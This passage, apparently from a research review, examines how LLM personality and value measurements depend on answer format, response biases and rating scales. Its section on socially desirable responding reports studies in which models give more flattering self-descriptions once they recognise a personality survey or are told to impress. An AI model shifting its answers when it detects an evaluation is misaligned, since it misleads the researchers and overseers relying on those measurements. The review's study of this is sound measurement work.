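The format check in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, in which GPT-5.4 played 50 fictional characters, is more reassuring. The prompt described each character with 40 pairs of opposite adjectives, each pair scored from 1 to 100 based on people's ratings. In one of the 500 scenarios, someone is being bullied at work while a newer colleague watches. The model could have the character show a different emotion from the one felt (surface acting), work to change the feeling itself (deep acting), or show the feeling openly (genuine expression).

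The researchers correlated the characters' traits with the share of scenarios in which the model chose each strategy, and then with the model's average likelihood rating for each strategy. The table lists the correlation from choices first and the one from ratings second. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism.

| Trait | Surface acting | Deep acting | Genuine expression |
|---|---|---|---|
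| Conscientiousness | −.45 / −.28 | +.60 / +.63 | −.57 / −.52 |
| Emotional stability | −.35 / −.37 | +.52 / +.50 | −.52 / −.50 |
| Agreeableness | −.28 / +.12 | +.14 / +.24 | −.07 / +.19 |
| Extraversion | +.11 / −.02 | −.20 / −.29 | +.18 / +.12 |
| Openness | +.06 / +.18 | −.01 / −.01 | −.03 / +.07 |

Only the six correlations for conscientiousness and emotional stability are statistically significant in both formats. Most of these are nearly the same size in both, though the one between conscientiousness and surface acting is clearly weaker in the ratings. Four of the other nine change sign, but none of those four is significant in either format.

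Even here, the formats could differ on agreeableness. Its three correlations with ratings are all positive, as if agreeable characters found every strategy a little more likely. The choice format can't produce this pattern because the three shares always add up to 100%. The correlations are too weak to prove anything, but they are consistent with ratings picking up an overall level across strategies that choices don't.

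### Disagreement across 25 models

Contreras measured 25 models with both statements and scenarios, and the models' order on one was unrelated to their order on the other. The correlation between the two averaged −.067 across 12 tendencies, such as hedging or refusing requests. Each tendency had 20 statements and five scenarios.

Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this. The scenario scores are probably less reliable than the statement scores, because they are based on five scenarios rather than 20 statements. But even if their reliability were only .30, that of the statement scores .90, and the true correlation .70, the observed correlation would be about .36. With 25 models, a single correlation can easily be off by .2, but an average over 12 tendencies should be steadier. The average could still hide real agreement on some tendencies and opposite orders on others.

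The two versions also require different kinds of judgment. To rate a statement on verbosity such as "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question", a model has to generalise over its replies to many users. In one scenario, all four options begin by providing exactly three bullet points and differ only in what comes next. The model can choose based on that one request, without describing itself in general. Contreras concludes that the scenarios engage a different response process, and suggests that a forced-choice study could separate the effect of the format from that of the content.

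Researchers who study values instead of traits find similar shifts. They often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes benevolence, security and power. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares ten models' answers to a values questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts between values. In the conflicts, the models generally gave less priority to abstract values concerned with society as a whole and more to personal agency, established practices and the welfare of people close by. As in Contreras's study, the content changed along with the format, because the questionnaire has general statements such as "They believe everyone should have equal opportunities in life", while the conflicts have specific stakes.

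*STONIC* (2026) extends the comparison to free text. For 14 models, the ranking of the ten values in a questionnaire was almost unrelated to their ranking in what the models wrote about concrete situations (a rank correlation of .037). Two other interfaces gave profiles that resembled each other more than either resembled the free text. Conformity was among the top two values in both, alongside benevolence in one and self-direction in the other.

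### The dispute over the direction of the effect

The literature review in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes the direction of the format's effect on models' answers as disputed. On one side it places Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who corrected models' survey answers for the order and labelling of the options and found them close to random. On the other it places Kabir and colleagues, who found that models' cultural leanings became stronger when the models no longer had to pick from a list.

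As described, these two findings are compatible. In both, answers picked from a list carry a weaker signal, in one case because little of it is left after correction and in the other because free answers show more. The review also cites Moore and colleagues, who found that models were relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions.

A spot check in CDEval, an earlier benchmark of scenarios with two options, provides evidence for the opposite direction. Didenko and colleagues report that five of six free-text answers by GPT-4 favoured neither option. Forcing a choice would have turned those five answers into preferences. Six answers are very few, but the mechanism is plausible.

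"Forced choice" has a wider meaning in this debate than in the rest of the literature on traits. It covers any question where the respondent must pick one of the listed answers, including a rating on a Likert scale. The studies by Kabir, Moore and their colleagues therefore compare closed questions with open ones, and don't show whether ratings or choices between statements give the stronger profile.

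A choice between two options can exaggerate a model's leaning in one study and report it accurately in another, depending on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model leans towards the same value in every scenario, but only by 55% to 45%. At temperature 0 it picks that value every time and scores 100%, so a slight preference looks like a strong one. At temperature 1 it scores about 55%. Temperature affects ratings less. If the model is split 55% to 45% between ratings of 5 and 4, its average is 5 at temperature 0 and 4.55 at temperature 1.

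Research on human surveys gives no simple rule either. Didenko and colleagues quote McClendon's warning that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another". They also cite Chan's finding that the layout of the options can change how answers to different questions correlate.

### Object, content or format

The comparisons differ in what changed between the two versions and in what the researchers were trying to put in order.

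| Comparison | What changed | What is put in order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Format | Five traits within each of six models | Same broad order, different distances |
| *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* | Format | 50 characters played by one model | Same direction for the clear correlations |
| Contreras | Format and content | 25 models | Unrelated orders |
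| *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* | Format and content | Ten values within each of ten models | Shifted priorities |

The formats agreed fairly well where the content stayed the same and poorly where it changed. The change in content is an obvious possible explanation, but the third column suggests another.

Fictional characters can differ widely in their traits. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, Tuvok from *Star Trek: Voyager* scores 91 out of 100 on conscientiousness, and Ava Coleman from *Abbott Elementary* scores 14. GPT-5.4 chose deep acting for Tuvok in 98% of the scenarios and for Coleman in 35%. Only a drastic change of format would reverse their order. Models describing themselves are much closer together. On the five scales that Contreras derived from the statements, the standard deviation between models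 was only 0.32 to 0.66 points on a 5-point scale. With differences this small, even a modest format effect can change the order of the models if it varies from model to model.

Even with the same format and scenarios, the profile also depends on whether the model is given a character. When GPT-5.4 answered 50 of the scenarios without a character, it chose deep acting 68% of the time. Adding only a character's name and the work it came from lowered that share to 37%, averaged over the 50 characters. A result about characters may therefore not carry over to the model in its default state.

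Didenko and colleagues varied the model's role in 224 scenarios, each with two defensible options. The model advised someone, acted itself, chose on a person's behalf or judged what somebody else did. Across 20 models, the ranking held up better than chance when the role changed, but the scores moved, and some models were five or six times as sensitive to the role as others. Part of the ranking's stability may be an artefact, because the researchers always printed the options in the same order and the option that counted towards the score was usually the second one. A model that consistently favoured the second option would keep its rank in every role.

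The instructions given to a model can also widen the gap between formats. When Okada and colleagues told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to make a good impression, the profiles from ratings changed much more than those from graded pairs.

None of these studies changes only the format while comparing a large group of models in their default state. Contreras's material would allow this, because the same 25 models could rate how likely they are to give each of the four replies in a scenario instead of choosing one. If the ratings put the models in the same order as the choices did, the disagreement with the self-descriptions would come from the content. If they didn't, the answer format would be enough to reorder the models. Another way to test this would be to keep the self-descriptions but change their format, by having the models choose between pairs of them.

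## Answers driven by the scale instead of the statement

A model that answers 4 out of 5 to "I worry about things" describes itself as fairly neurotic. If it also answers 4 to "I keep my cool", the two answers contradict each other, and the model may simply favour the upper end of the scale. A tendency to favour one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says is called a directional response bias.

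In a single answer, the bias looks exactly like a trait. Researchers can separate the two by comparing answers to statements with opposite keying:

| Cause | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|
| More neuroticism | Higher | Lower |
| Bias towards high numbers | Higher | Higher |
| Wish to make a good impression | Lower | Higher |
| Random noise | Higher or lower by chance | Higher or lower by chance |

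A wish to make a good impression affects these two answers in the same way as low neuroticism, so comparing the answers can't distinguish between the two causes. Averaging over many items cancels out noise but not a directional bias.

Repeating the questionnaire doesn't expose the bias either. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. The answers were repeatable enough for the researchers to identify a model from its profile, but a model that always favours high numbers would be just as easy to recognise.

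### Separating the bias from the trait

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a sum of a trait, a bias and noise:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, and $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level in scale points. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so the trait shifts answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions. The bias $b_i$ shifts both in the same direction, upwards if it is positive, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise.

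Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The mean answer to the forward-keyed items, $\bar{R}_f$, is then about $\theta + b$. The mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, $\bar{R}_r$, taken before any reversal, is about $2m - \theta + b$. Half the difference between the two means gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r) \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

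Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the difference is 0.2, so the trait estimate is 3.2, just above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 4.0, which is 1.0 above the midpoint, so the bias is 1.0. The forward-keyed items alone would give a high score of 4.2, while the reverse-keyed items alone would give a low score of 2.2 after reversal (6 − 3.8).

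In a questionnaire that mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the usual average score is $\theta + (1 - 2p)b$, where $p$ is the share of reverse-keyed items. With a quarter of the items reverse-keyed, the model in the example would score 3.7. With half reverse-keyed, the bias cancels and the score is 3.2. Balanced keying therefore keeps this bias out of the average score without statistical modelling.

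Li and colleagues base their rating index on the gap between forward-keyed and reversed scores, which is twice the size of the bias. Llama-3.1-8B has a gap of 4.7 points, so its average bias is about 2.35 points out of a possible 3.

Reverse-keyed items only help if researchers score them correctly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, had language models answer a 68-item survey in the role of 100 real Lithuanian employees. They also corrected the scoring of an earlier study, which had not reversed the models' answers to the 13 reverse-keyed items before comparing them with the human answers. The main conclusion stayed the same after the correction, but the models' ranking changed.

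### 56 models compared with people

*Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* gave early evidence of a problem when it reported that models' answers to personality tests deviate systematically from typical human ones. Meyer and colleagues measured how much of the difference between models comes from directional bias. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and to ten proprietary models, including three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people.

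If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high answers to the forward-keyed items should have low answers to the reverse-keyed ones, giving a negative correlation. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation should be positive. It was negative in people and positive in models for every trait:

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
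| Openness | −.73 | +.73 | +.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 | +.57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 | +.74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 | +.55 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 | +.59 |

The last column leaves out five open models that gave the same number to every item. They are the purest cases of directional bias, but the result holds without them.

Under the response equation, a correlation of $\rho$ means bias accounts for $(1 + \rho)/2$ of the systematic variation between respondents. This share was 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people. Without the five constant responders, the models' share would still be roughly 78–87%.

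Reverse-keyed items often contain a negation, which models handle unreliably, and this could have affected the correlations. When Meyer and colleagues recalculated them using only reverse-keyed items without negation, none changed by more than .08.

### Why biased answers can look reliable

Researchers often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, meaning how strongly the answers to its items correlate once answers to reverse-keyed items are flipped. They usually take high consistency as a sign that the items measure the same trait. To test whether this holds for models, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking to the Big Five scales, for a total of 29 instruments. In an earlier study, 1,507 people had completed these 24 questionnaires and choice tasks. Some of the 29 instruments had no reverse-keyed items, while others had equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed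 items.

In models, instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items were less consistent, with a correlation of −.95 across the instruments. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was .61. Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability index, ranged from .85 to .96 on these instruments, which researchers would normally accept as good. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and in one choice task alpha was −.52. In people, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and consistency was only −.41, and balanced instruments stayed consistent.

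The response equation explains this pattern. After reversal, a bias makes the scores on two items with the same keying move together and the scores on two items with opposite keying move apart. If $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the trait between respondents and $\sigma_b^2$ that of the bias, the average covariance between items is approximately

$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1 - 2p)^2\sigma_b^2$$

When all items are forward-keyed, the bias counts in full and looks like agreement about a trait. When half are reverse-keyed, only the trait variance remains. The average across pairs of items can then drop slightly below zero, because a balanced set has more pairs with opposite keying than with the same keying. Ten items, for example, form 25 pairs with opposite keying and 20 with the same keying.

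Changing the prompt made little difference. Meyer and colleagues tried ten variants of the procedure, including reversing the scale and presenting all items in a single conversation, and the correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95.

### How much bias remains in capable models

Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −.14 to −.25 across traits and was never statistically significant.

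The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their median bias matched that of individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. On an index that averages over personality and risk instruments, the mean was .23 for proprietary models and .48 for open ones, while the average person scored .09.

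That last comparison makes the models look worse than they are. Meyer and colleagues averaged many people's answers to remove noise, but averaging also cancels the biases of people who lean in opposite directions. The comparison with individual people avoids this problem, although noise makes each person's biases look larger. Ten proprietary models are also too few for firm conclusions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones.

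### What the variance share leaves open

A bias share of 81–90% describes the differences between models, not how much of any one model's answer comes from bias, so it depends on how much the models differ in the trait. Suppose the biases of a group of models have a standard deviation of 0.25 scale points. If their trait levels have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, the bias share is 86%. If their trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same biases give a share of only 20%. In the first case, each model's score could still be accurate to within a fraction of a point, but the scores would be nearly useless for ranking the models.

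Developers train their models towards similar goals, so small trait differences between them are plausible. The nine models in Shao and colleagues' study shared a profile, with mostly high ratings for agreeableness and fairness and low ones for dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulses. A uniform preference for high or low numbers couldn't produce both, so the content of the items must have mattered. The variance share doesn't reflect this because it leaves out whatever all models have in common.

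Meyer and colleagues, in contrast, found that their models clustered near the midpoint of every trait. This may be partly because their panel consists mostly of smaller open models. The limits of the scale also contribute, because on a 5-point scale the bias and the trait's distance from the midpoint can't add up to more than 2. A model with a bias of 1.5 therefore gets a trait estimate between 2.5 and 3.5, whatever its actual level of the trait.

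Some of the measured bias may also come from items that don't fit a language model. A model that rejects both "I love parties" and "I avoid crowds" is counted as having a negative bias. Shao and colleagues recorded an item as unanswered if retries produced no valid answer, which happened for 13% of all items but 25% of the extraversion items in their Big Five questionnaire. A prompt that accepts only a number hides such cases. Ill-fitting items can't explain the bias in choices between gambles, though, because those choices don't presuppose a body or a social life.

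Meyer and colleagues, like Contreras, counted related models as separate respondents, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published confidence intervals suggest. Their use of temperature 0 probably matters little, because the link between keying and consistency also appeared when they read the open models' token probabilities directly.

None of this rules out real differences between models. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is. They separated the variance in the 74.9 million ratings into what all models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its reactions to particular words, and noise. The reactions to particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for associations with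 gender. A model's deviations on 13 of the scales also predicted its deviations on the remaining scale better than other models' deviations did.

The 16.9% may include some response habits. The statistical model removes only a constant shift, so if one language model spreads its ratings more widely than the others, the difference counts as a reaction to particular words. The language models also rated words, not themselves, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict behaviour.

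### Why this doesn't settle the case for forced choice

Forced choice cancels a tendency to agree with everything, because the model has to choose between two statements. The model may still prefer the option with a particular label, which also counts as directional bias. Some tasks in the risk battery, for example, asked for a choice between gambles. If option B is riskier in every problem, a model that always picks B seems to love risk. If A is riskier in half of the problems, the same habit makes the model look cautious in that half.

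Meyer and colleagues found the same link between keying and consistency in these choice tasks as in the questionnaires. High consistency depended on the risky option usually carrying the same label, and balancing the labels eliminated it. They conclude that choice tasks are, if anything, more sensitive to the bias than self-reports are.

The evidence from individual tasks is harder to interpret. In one task, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gambles were about gains or losses, so a model that takes risks to avoid losses but not to make gains would appear to favour one label. In another, people saw the options in random order, but the models saw them in a fixed order.

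Choosing between gambles also differs from choosing between self-descriptions, so these results don't show how strong the bias would be in a forced-choice questionnaire. But they show that forcing a choice doesn't prevent the bias if the labels are unbalanced. In a paired questionnaire, researchers can balance the labels by showing each pair in both orders, which serves the same purpose as reverse-keyed items on a rating scale.

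Meyer and colleagues propose a simple remedy that they haven't tested, which is to reverse the rating scale on half of the items so that 1 means "very accurate" instead of 5. A model that answers 4 to everything would then score 4 on one half and 2 on the other, which averages to the midpoint. Reversing the scale on all items doesn't work, because the bias still moves every answer in the same direction.

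Reversing the scale's labels should work if a model favours certain numbers or positions. If it favours the word "accurate" instead, it will still choose that word at the other end of the scale, and the bias will remain. Statements with opposite content deal with both kinds of bias, but someone has to write them and check that they measure the same trait. Researchers could apply both methods to the same items to find out whether a model's bias is towards numbers or words.

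Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. Five models answered yes-or-no questions about legal texts, each in several versions, such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

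However, this conclusion depends on a questionable comparison. Braun also asked a neutral version with two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void", and compared how often the models answered "no" with how often they chose the second option. This is the wrong baseline for the "disagree" version, where "no" means the first option.

Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" versions directly avoids the problem. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of the two, so half of its answers should be "yes". For the 3,394 English questions, Braun's published counts give these shares:

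| Model | "Yes" answers over both versions |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |

Four of the five models therefore leaned towards "yes", and GPT-4o was nearly balanced. By the same calculation, all five leaned towards "yes" in Polish, while in German some leaned towards "yes" and others towards "no". These are older models, and the questions were about documents.

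On the personality questionnaire too, some of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones. The researchers therefore doubt that acquiescence, or a trained habit of pleasing the user, explains the bias. The bias was also too stable within each model to be noise. Socially desirable responding would mostly show up in their trait estimates, because it pushes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers apart. Meyer and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

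### Preferred numbers and different ranges

Models also have habits with numbers that don't simply push answers up or down. Most of the evidence comes from models scoring texts or drawings, so it may not apply to self-description.

A model's answers sometimes pile up on a few numbers, a pattern called heaping. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. In one comparison with other graders, all 15 of its grades were either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written justifications were coherent. The average of all 150 grades was 5.03, far from almost every grade it gave.

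Licht and colleagues suspect that models learn such preferences in training. They note that "25 percent" appears about five million times in one large collection of training text, and "24 percent" and "26 percent" about one million times each. Different models also favour different numbers. When Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rated the same texts for fear of immigration, their agreement was .08 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

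Other models avoid the ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), GPT-5 scored drawings from a clinical test. It gave the top score of 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 that deserved a 5. Most errors were one point, so a check that accepts answers within one point of the correct score would miss the problem.

The choice of scale can also change the scores. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score 11,700 texts on 16 scales. The scales differed in their number of points, whether they allowed decimals and whether they included negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved the average score by about a tenth of the scale's length. It also moved about 20% of the texts between the low, middle and high parts of the scale.

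The effect varied with what the models were rating. Between 29% and 40% of texts changed toxicity category, but only 8–10% changed sentiment category. Toxicity ranges from absent to strong, while sentiment ranges between two opposites. On scales with negative numbers, models apparently took 0 to mean "not toxic", although 0 was the midpoint, and so rated many more texts as highly toxic. Detailed scoring instructions didn't reduce the effect. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that grade other models' answers. Shifting the scale's range of numbers lowered scores on the Arena-Hard benchmark by 7.5 points.

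A tenth of the length of a 1-to-5 scale is 0.4 points, about as large as the typical differences between models in Contreras's self-ratings. If self-ratings are equally sensitive to the scale, researchers can't safely compare a score from a 5-point questionnaire with one from a 7-point questionnaire, even after rescaling. Comparing several models on the same scale is safer, as long as the scale affects them all in the same way.

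Balanced keying doesn't correct for a model's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose a model would average 4.6 on forward-keyed items and 1.4 on reverse-keyed ones if it used the whole of a five-point scale. If it instead moves every answer halfway towards the midpoint, the averages become 3.8 and 2.2. The estimated bias is still zero, but the trait estimate drops from 4.6 to 3.8.

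## Answers chosen to look good

Balanced keying cancels a tendency to choose high or low numbers, but it doesn't correct answers that are too flattering. Psychologists call it socially desirable responding when a respondent gives the answer that makes a good impression instead of the one that describes their actual behaviour. For a language model, the term describes a pattern of answers and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

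*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Edwards, who in 1953 described how people are more likely to claim traits that are judged desirable. This link alone doesn't prove that anyone exaggerates, because most people may really have more good traits than bad ones. Researchers therefore often look at how answers change when respondents have more reason to impress.

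### Questions asked alone and together

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues looked for such a change in models. They used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire with a 5-point scale and varied the number of questions in each prompt from 1 to 20, starting a new conversation for every prompt. The purpose of the test is hard to tell from one question but obvious from 20.

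GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end on every trait. The last column gives the change in human standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another.

| Trait | One question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
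| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Increasing the number of questions from 1 to 10 moved scores by an average of 1.06 human standard deviations in GPT-4, 0.98 in Llama 3, 0.62 in Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 in Llama 2. Salecha and colleagues concluded that larger and newer models were more biased, but developers have since replaced all these models.

The researchers explain the shift by the models' ability to recognise an evaluation. After seeing five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was completing such a survey, its answers to single questions shifted about as much as when it saw five questions at once. Paraphrasing the questions or changing their order made little difference. Reversing the direction of all the items roughly halved the shift.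 A growing tendency to agree can't fully explain the shift, because it would have pushed most scores the other way on the reversed items.

The experiment's weak point is its baseline, GPT-4's answers to single questions, most of which averaged close to 3, the midpoint of the scale. A model may answer 3 to an isolated statement about parties because the statement doesn't apply to it, and then answer like a person once the prompt looks like a questionnaire for people. The experiment shows that the scores depend on how many questions the model sees, but not that the single-question scores are the accurate ones.

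In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 answer four health questionnaires as "a random member of the public", with the items shown either one at a time or all together. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly more desirable when the items appeared together. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw the items together.

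GPT-4o mini's average depression score, for instance, fell from 17.5 when the items were shown in isolation to 5.6 when they were shown together, on a scale that goes up to 27. The average in a large German population survey was about 3, so the isolated answers were implausibly high for a member of the public, and the more "desirable" answers were also more realistic. O'Malley uses the human averages only as a rough guide, and notes that the design can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from other effects of showing the items together.

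### Why matched pairs should help

In the Thurstonian model, a respondent picks the statement with the higher utility. A tendency to look good can enter this model as an extra term:

$$u_i = m_i + \lambda_i\theta_a + w\,d_i + e_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the desirability of statement $i$, and $w$ is the weight the respondent gives to looking good, which is zero for an honest respondent. Desirability affects a choice between statements $i$ and $k$ only through the difference $w(d_i - d_k)$. This difference is zero when the statements are equally desirable, however large $w$ is, and otherwise favours the more desirable one.

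We can quantify this with the desirability ratings that Okada and colleagues collected. Suppose a respondent honestly leans towards "Contradict others" in both of the pairs below, with a difference in utility of 0.5 and a combined random variance of 1. When trying to look good, the respondent adds 0.3 units of utility for each point of desirability.

| "Contradict others" (3.2) against | Chosen when honest | Chosen when looking good |
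|---|---|---|
| "Am not interested in abstract ideas" (3.2) | 69% | about 70% |
| "Complete tasks successfully" (9.0) | 69% | 11% |

The choice in the matched pair hardly changes, while the unmatched pair makes a blunt respondent look diligent. Li and colleagues allowed a gap of two points on their ten-point scale, and at the same weight even that gap would move an evenly split choice to 73%.

The calculation assumes that the respondent's idea of a good impression agrees with the ratings used for matching. A job applicant, for example, wants to look like a good employee, which isn't quite the same as looking like a good person.

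### Faking resistance in people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) combined 82 samples totalling 106,266 people. Some studies asked the same people to answer once honestly and once while faking. Others compared groups, such as job applicants and people with nothing to gain. The table compares these results with those of earlier meta-analyses of questionnaires that present statements one at a time. All figures are standardised differences, and positive ones mean scores moved towards the desirable end.

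| Trait | Told to fake, single statements | Told to fake, forced choice | Applicants, single statements | Applicants, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Openness | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The forced-choice columns cover partly ipsative questionnaires, whose totals can vary somewhat between respondents. Forced choice reduced faking on most traits, but hardly at all on conscientiousness, the trait employers probably value most. Applicants can apparently tell which of two likeable statements suits the job.

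Fully ipsative questionnaires did even worse when researchers told people to fake. Conscientiousness scores rose by 1.08 and extraversion scores by 0.87, while agreeableness scores fell by 0.49. Because the total is fixed, respondents can raise some scores only by lowering others, and these people seem to have known which ones to lower. However, this result comes from only 366 people.

An earlier meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow (2019) was more favourable to forced choice. Martínez and Salgado report that in it, faking raised forced-choice scores by only 0.23 for conscientiousness, 0.19 for agreeableness and 0.16 for extraversion. They object that most of the data came from one study of more than 120,000 people, whose "honest" group probably believed that their answers counted for selection. If both groups were faking, the difference between them would be small in any format. But Martínez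 and Salgado's own forced-choice figure for applicants' conscientiousness comes from nine samples totalling 93,840 people, so one or two very large samples may dominate it too.

In a third meta-analysis, published in 2023, Speer and colleagues directly compared how well the two formats resist faking. Okada and colleagues use this meta-analysis as their human benchmark, but warn that it pools different questionnaires and scoring methods, and that the original studies didn't always control for desirability.

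### Nine models told to impress

Okada and colleagues ran the most careful test of matched pairs in language models. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of each statement 30 times, using instructions from studies with human raters. The two models' average ratings correlated at .993. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at .95 with existing human ratings. This is good evidence that the models' ratings reflect what people consider desirable, although the comparison with human ratings covered single words, not full statements.

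A program then chose 30 pairs from 98 statements. It first minimised the largest gap in desirability within any pair, then the overall mismatch. Each trait had to appear 12 times and each combination of two traits three times. In the final questionnaire, the largest gap was 0.18 points on the 9-point scale, and the average was 0.03.

The researchers tested three models from each of the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, all of which now have successors. Each model played the 50 personas with known profiles and answered the same 60 statements as ratings and as graded pairs. It did this once with the persona told to be as honest as possible and once with the persona asked for answers that give "a really good impression".

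For each trait, Okada and colleagues subtracted a persona's honest score from its score under the second instruction. They then divided the average change over the 50 personas by the standard deviation of the changes:

$$d_z = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{SD_{\Delta}}$$

They flip the sign for neuroticism so that a positive value always means a more desirable profile. They treat values up to 0.2 as negligible and advise against using a format with values above 0.5.

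The instruction to impress made rating scores more desirable in all 45 combinations of nine models and five traits. On graded pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero. Averaged over traits, the shift was above 0.5 for most models on ratings and typically below 0.5 on graded pairs. Some models still shifted noticeably on the pairs, and more capable models weren't consistently more resistant.

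The index depends on both the size of a shift and how uniform it is. An average change of 0.3 gives a $d_z$ of 3 if the standard deviation of the changes is 0.1, but only 0.5 if it is 0.6.

Noisier scores therefore make the same shift look smaller, and scores from 30 answers are probably noisier than scores from 60. This may explain part of the difference between the formats, but noise alone is unlikely to bring large shifts close to zero. Okada and colleagues describe the shifts on ratings as similar in size to human faking, but the comparison is complicated because studies of people often divide by the spread of the scores instead of the spread of the changes.

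### Why the shift almost disappears

The published list of pairs suggests an explanation. Okada and colleagues required 40% to 60% of the pairs to be mixed-keyed, because such pairs help recover the level of each trait. The final list has 12 mixed-keyed pairs, the minimum allowed, and each contains a neuroticism statement. For example, "Respect others", which counts for agreeableness, is paired with "Remain calm under pressure", which counts against neuroticism.

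Once neuroticism is counted as emotional stability, none of the 12 pairs is mixed. A respondent that improves on all five traits by the same amount therefore changes its choice only in pairs whose statements have different loadings.

This is why instructing a model to impress has little effect on its questionnaire scores. But a real improvement on all five traits would have just as little effect, so the pairs can't show whether a general rise is faked.

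Ignoring the general level should weaken the match between the estimated traits and the ones the researchers assigned. Okada and colleagues measured this match by correlating the two across the 50 personas, using the honest answers. They call a correlation of at least .70 strong and one between .50 and .70 acceptable. The correlations were often higher with ratings, but most of the forced-choice ones were at least .50.

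A rough calculation shows how much of the loss could come from the general level. The assigned traits tend to go together, as they do in people. After reversing neuroticism, the average correlation between them is .31. The variance of a persona's average over the five traits is therefore

$$\frac{1 + 4 \times .31}{5} \approx .45$$

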